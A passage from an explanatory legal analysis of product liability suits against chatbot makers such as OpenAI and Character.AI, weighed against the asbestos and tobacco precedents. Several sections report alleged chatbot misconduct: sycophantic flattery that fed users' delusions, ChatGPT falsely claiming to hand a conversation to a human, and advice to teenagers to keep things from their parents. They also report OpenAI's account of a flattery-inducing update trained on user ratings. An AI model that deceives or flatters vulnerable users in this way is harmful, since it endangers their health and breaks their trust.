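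Her ruling also left the hardest part of the product question for later. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects in the app, but the violence in *Mortal Kombat* also reaches the player only through software. In the part on Google, she accepted that the language model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its replies, could be a defect. That manner consists almost entirely of expression, so a trial would have had to decide whether to treat it as a defect in the app or as expression.

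In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants in Garcia appeal early, although the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, had filed a brief supporting an appeal. On 7 January 2026, before any trial, the parties announced a settlement but did not disclose most of its terms. In a joint statement with Bergman's firm, Character.AI promised to keep working on safety for teenagers and to urge other companies to adopt similar standards.

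Rinkerman notes that Aaron Mak of Politico called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". The ruling is a much weaker precedent than *Borel*, in which an appeals court upheld a jury's verdict. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### The cases against OpenAI

The next rulings may come from California. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco brought together twelve suits against OpenAI as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, number 5431. Bergman's firm and its partners had asked for this, and OpenAI supported the request. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, opposed it, as did one other plaintiff.

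The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused all challenges to the complaints until the cases had a permanent judge, and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers had told the court to expect 50 or more. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated OpenAI's liability as an open question.

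In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said that product liability does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. It also said that requiring the chatbot not to discuss self-harm, as the family demanded, would violate the First Amendment.

In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It again argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

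Congress could settle by statute whether a chatbot is a product, but not whether the First Amendment protects its output. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems.

### Memory, shut-offs and flattery

Whether design and content can be separated may depend on the feature. The petition from Bergman's firm lists several alleged defects in ChatGPT, beginning with a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details". This feature keeps what users have told ChatGPT and draws on it in later conversations. It works the same way whether a user is planning dinners or in despair. A jury could ask whether OpenAI should have switched it off for children, or deleted the stored details after a week, without finding fault with anything ChatGPT said.

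The jury would still have to read the conversations to learn whether the memory feature had made a user dependent. Goldman could object that the claim then depends on content again, but using the conversations as evidence of what the feature did is different from holding the company liable for what they said. If the jury concluded that the same replies would have done the same harm without the memory feature, the claim would fail.

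A missing shut-off is a harder case. The Raines say in their complaint that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations and already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis lines and other help more than 100 times. Those referrals may show that its safeguards worked, but they also show that the system often recognised what he was talking about, so the dispute is over whether it should have continued the conversation.

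A court could order a chatbot to end conversations about a particular subject without deciding what the chatbot should have said, but the company would have to monitor what users write and treat that subject differently from the rest. Snap could have removed its speed filter without reading anyone's messages. An order to stop discussing a subject looks much more like a restriction on speech, so OpenAI's First Amendment argument is strongest here.

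It is also uncertain whether a shut-off is the safer design. Hepburn told Bergman that AI companies used to halt such conversations by default, and that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now continue them while offering sources of help. She said Character.AI still halts them but relies on keywords. A keyword filter would probably have missed Sewell's last messages.

One allegation about shut-offs avoids much of this difficulty. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who killed himself, say ChatGPT falsely told him that it was handing the conversation over to a human, according to McGuireWoods' *Product Liability & Mass Tort Monitor* (2025). A jury would have to read that message, but only to decide whether ChatGPT had the handover function the message described.

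Sycophancy fits Bergman's distinction worst, because flattery consists of what the chatbot says. Engineers can measure how often a model agrees with its users, but agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or in danger, and somebody has to decide when that is. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises another problem, which is that it may be impossible to trace a particular reply to a particular design choice. The plaintiffs in *Lemmon v. Snap*, by contrast, could point to a specific design choice, the speed filter.

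### A product that keeps changing

Chatbot makers can change their products and have done so, whereas asbestos makers could not redesign a fibre that was harmful in itself. Character.AI barred children from its chatbots after Garcia sued. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model at issue in most of the suits against it, in May 2024 and retired it in February 2026.

Such changes help plaintiffs show that a safer design was possible, but courts usually keep evidence of later safety improvements from juries so that companies are not afraid to make them. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability claims. It let a jury hear that a vehicle maker had switched to a stronger metal for its gearboxes after an accident. If ChatGPT is a product, the families' lawyers in San Francisco could try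 to use the retirement of GPT-4o in the same way.

Changes to the chatbots also help the companies. When the Nelson family sued, OpenAI's spokesman said the conversations had taken place on a version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. For decades, asbestos lawyers could use what they had proved about the fibre in one trial to prepare for the next. After a verdict on GPT-4o, the next family would still have to prove that a newer model had the same defect.

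## What chatbot makers knew and whether their products cause the harm

Even if courts treat chatbots as products, Bergman's comparison depends on whether the makers knew their chatbots were dangerous and whether the chatbots caused the injuries. Most of the public evidence on both questions concerns OpenAI.

### What OpenAI knew

On 6 November 2025, SMVLC and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits in California against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four concern the suicides of Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. In the other three, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks say ChatGPT drew them into delusions that made them lose jobs, money or their health. All seven people first used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks such as schoolwork, recipes and research.

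In its press release, the Social Media Victims Law Center alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, ahead of Google's Gemini. The center also alleges that leading safety researchers resigned in protest, and that OpenAI could detect and interrupt dangerous conversations but chose not to. Bergman accused OpenAI of putting "engagement metrics over human safety".

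No court has decided whether these allegations are true. If they are, the rushed testing would show that the company was careless about dangers it had not looked for. The allegation closest to the asbestos cases is that OpenAI ignored internal warnings about GPT-4o's sycophancy, but the press release quotes none of those warnings.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and within days the company began withdrawing the update. Its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health.

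OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to give more answers like the ones that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes reduced the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o, the standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the new version anyway and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

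That admission would help a plaintiff relying on *Borel*, which required a manufacturer to test its own product. But it covers an update that lasted only a few days. Amaurie Lacey and Zane Shamblin died that summer, after OpenAI had restored an earlier version that it called more balanced. Their families' lawyers will have to show that this version was dangerous too.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users showed signs of distress. It also compares clinicians' ratings of answers from GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations.

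| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Reduction in undesired answers, GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million that spring, so 0.15% would be 750,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect, that its system flags some of them wrongly and that the estimates may change.

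The clinicians' ratings suggest that a safer design was possible, at least by late 2025. OpenAI chose conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so the ratings do not measure how often GPT-4o gave bad answers in ordinary use. The clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the answers.

These figures show that OpenAI knew by October 2025 that many people in crisis were using its product, but not what it knew in May 2024. In its post about the sycophantic update, OpenAI said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. It could therefore argue that it had not known of the risk before then. The asbestos makers' similar defence failed in *Borel* because of decades of published research, but OpenAI could point to a much shorter history.

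OpenAI also disputes, in effect, the allegation that it left its safeguards switched off. It has written that some safeguards failed because the software that rates dangerous content underestimated how serious the content was, and that it was working to make safeguards more reliable in long conversations. In a later post, it called recognising a risk that builds up gradually "a difficult, long-term challenge". A safeguard that fails may still be a design defect, but a company is far more likely to have to pay punitive damages if it deliberately leaves one off.

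Nothing that OpenAI has published resembles the Sumner Simpson papers. Simpson wanted a trade magazine to stay silent about asbestosis, whereas OpenAI described its own mistake within a week of withdrawing the update. OpenAI may still have hidden other mistakes. If its executives discussed hiding a danger, the evidence would be in internal records that the families' lawyers can demand before trial. Finding it could take years, as Ron Motley found the Simpson papers nine years after Borel sued.

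### Why asbestos was a strong case

Plaintiffs in these suits usually have to prove both general causation, that a product can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation, that it caused this person's harm. Borel was an insulation worker, so his diagnosis came close to proving both. Asbestosis is by definition caused by asbestos, and mesothelioma, the cancer he developed later, rarely has any other cause.

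Most illnesses have several causes, so lawyers turn to statistics. Relative risk (RR) is the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 unexposed people fall ill each year, and 20 in every 100,000 exposed people do. The relative risk is 2. Ten of the 20 exposed patients would have fallen ill anyway, so the probability that the exposure caused any one patient's illness is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The general formula is:

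Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

A relative risk of 10 gives a 90% chance that the exposure caused an exposed person's illness, which is roughly the figure for a regular smoker with lung cancer. A relative risk of 1.2 gives 17%. A plaintiff in a civil case has to prove that a claim is more likely true than not, so some American courts look for a relative risk above 2, which puts the chance above 50%, when statistics are the main evidence.

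The formula assumes that the study compared similar groups and that the product only adds cases. If the product also makes people ill earlier than they otherwise would be, the formula can understate its effect. The result is an average, and evidence about a particular patient can raise or lower the figure for that patient.

### What studies of chatbot users have found

OpenAI's figures cannot be used to calculate a relative risk because they do not include a comparison with similar people who do not use ChatGPT. Any product this popular will have some distressed users. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 people in a group of 500 million would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. A list of users who have died therefore cannot show that ChatGPT raises the risk.

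Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people in 2025. They assigned participants to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the trial did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. It also had no group that went without a chatbot.

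Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed more than 20,000 American adults and reported in 2026 that daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The formula gives a probability of 23% if we treat that as a relative risk of 1.3 and assume that AI use caused the whole difference. Both assumptions favor the plaintiff, because depressed people may turn to AI for help, and higher odds overstate the relative risk of a condition as common as depression.

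Neither study provides a relative risk for suicide or delusions. Bergman has said that social media harm has no latency period. If the same is true of chatbots, researchers will not have to wait decades for results, as they did with asbestos. But chatbots change quickly, so a result for one model may not apply to the next.

### What a chat log can show

Goldman argues that this kind of harm usually can't be traced to a single cause. Pirate Wires complained that comparing social media to asbestos exaggerates the damage social media does. The numbers support the same complaint about chatbots. Irving Selikoff found signs of asbestosis in almost half of the insulation workers he examined, while OpenAI detected possible signs of suicidal planning in about one in 670 weekly users and did not know whether ChatGPT had contributed.

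Bergman's firm has chat logs, a kind of evidence that asbestos lawyers lacked. Nobody could tell which company's dust had scarred Borel's lungs, but a chat log identifies the product and records each exchange. It can also show how the product's behaviour changed.

Zane Shamblin's family says that when he asked ChatGPT a friendly question in 2023, it replied that it was a computer program without feelings. They allege that after the release of GPT-4o it used slang and endearments, and that it told him it loved him on the night he died in July 2025. This sequence supports the claim that a design change altered how the product responded to him. It is weaker evidence that the new design caused his death, because his own life also changed over those two years.

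For some injuries, few steps separate a chatbot's reply from the harm. Hannah Madden alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to leave her job, praised her resignation and advised her to overdraw her bank account. Allan Brooks, who says he had no history of mental illness, alleges that he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was telling him the truth about his supposed mathematical discovery, and that it reassured him every time. A jury would not need statistics on how much chatbot use raises the risk of delusions to conclude that this reassurance helped keep him deluded.

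Joe Ceccanti's history is more ambiguous. When doctors suspect that a drug is making a patient ill, they may stop it to see whether the patient recovers, and watch what happens if the patient takes it again. According to the press release, Ceccanti stopped using ChatGPT after his wife begged him to, then had withdrawal symptoms and a breakdown that put him in hospital. He improved briefly, went back to ChatGPT and quit therapy, then stopped again with a friend's help before he died. Bergman's firm interprets this as dependence, but a defence expert could say that an illness was running its course whether or not he was using the chatbot.

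The logs also leave out most of what happened to the person outside the chats, and users can delete them, as Amaurie Lacey did with most of his. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose which extracts to publish. Suicide cases also face a legal obstacle that asbestos cases did not, because courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's decision to die.

### The Los Angeles verdict

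The March 2026 trial of Meta and Google tested how a jury handles a harm with many possible causes. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley or KGM, started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. She said she became addicted to both, and that the addiction worsened her depression and distorted her view of her body. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial.

The plaintiff's lawyers used internal documents from Meta and Google, as lawyers suing asbestos and tobacco companies had used those companies' documents. One Meta document read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Another reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Meta required users to be at least 13.

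The companies argued that Kaley's troubles had other causes. They pointed to records of abuse at home and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube added that she had watched its short videos for only about a minute a day on average. But her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, Newsday (2026) reported.

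Ten of the 12 jurors sided with Kaley, one more than she needed. They found that both companies had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, knew the platforms could be dangerous for minors and failed to warn adequately of the danger. They awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm. After finding malice, oppression or fraud, they added $3 million in punitive damages, including $2.1 million against Meta.

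On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. Sunil's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) reported that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Kuhl also upheld the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026).

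ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that both companies had appealed by mid-July. Goldman thinks the appeals could succeed. In Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates*, he said one possibility was that the trials "get entirely vaporized".

If the verdict survives, it will weaken Goldman's point about single causes, because the families suing OpenAI in California can expect to argue under the same "substantial factor" test. But the verdict is only indirect evidence about chatbots. The jury heard about one woman who had used products other than chatbots since early childhood, and the damaging documents from Meta and Google concerned those products. Kuhl told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos and consider features such as infinite scroll. A jury in a ChatGPT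 case could hardly ignore the chatbot's replies, since the families say they caused the harm. The Los Angeles jury also found negligence, so its verdict did not test the strict liability that Bergman advocates.

### How states can avoid proving each injury

State governments can avoid much of this difficulty, as they did with tobacco. When Mississippi sued the cigarette makers over its Medicaid costs, it could use statistics about its patients as a group. With a relative risk of 1.2, the product would have caused the illness of about 167 of every 1,000 exposed patients. Any one of the 1,000 would probably lose a lawsuit that relied on statistics alone, because the chance that the product caused that patient's illness is only 17%. A state that has paid for the care of all 1,000 can claim the cost of the 167 without knowing which patients they are.

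Consumer protection laws can make the task easier still. They forbid companies to deceive customers or treat them unfairly, and a court can fine a company for each violation. A state suing over a false safety claim has to prove that the claim was misleading, but not that it made a particular child ill. If the state wants compensation as well as fines, it also needs evidence of harm.

Meta's case shows how much pressure such claims can create. In August 2026 it went on trial in Oakland against 29 states, which accused it of breaking state consumer protection laws and a federal children's privacy law. Meta calculated that it could face up to $1.4 trillion in penalties if it lost, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). It settled in the trial's second week without admitting liability.

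Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years. The total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms, and a separate agreement with Texas is worth up to $1 billion. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists the changes Meta agreed to make for users under 18, including a default limit of two hours a day, a block between midnight and 6 a.m. and an end to visible counts of likes. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that a federal judge approved the deal the same day.

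*Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026), from the Maryland Attorney General's Office, called the states' agreement with Meta one of the largest state consumer protection settlements outside those with the tobacco industry. Like the 1998 tobacco agreement, it changed how companies treat young customers, even though no jury decided the states' claims. New Mexico, which stayed out of the settlement, had already won in court. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge who likened Meta to a polluting factory ordered it to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm to young people. Meta said it would appeal.

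Other public bodies have had less success in court. A California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against the social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings and assured users that ChatGPT was safe while concealing serious risks. This allegation is closer to the accusation against the asbestos executives than a claim of careless testing is, but it too remains unproven. Florida wants damages as well as an end to the practices, so it will have to prove some harm.

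On 14 October, Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona says ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

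OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. It said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or practical tasks. That average can include a small number of teenagers who talk to it for hours and are the most likely to become dependent. For the deception claims, though, the states mainly need to compare what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety with what its staff knew.
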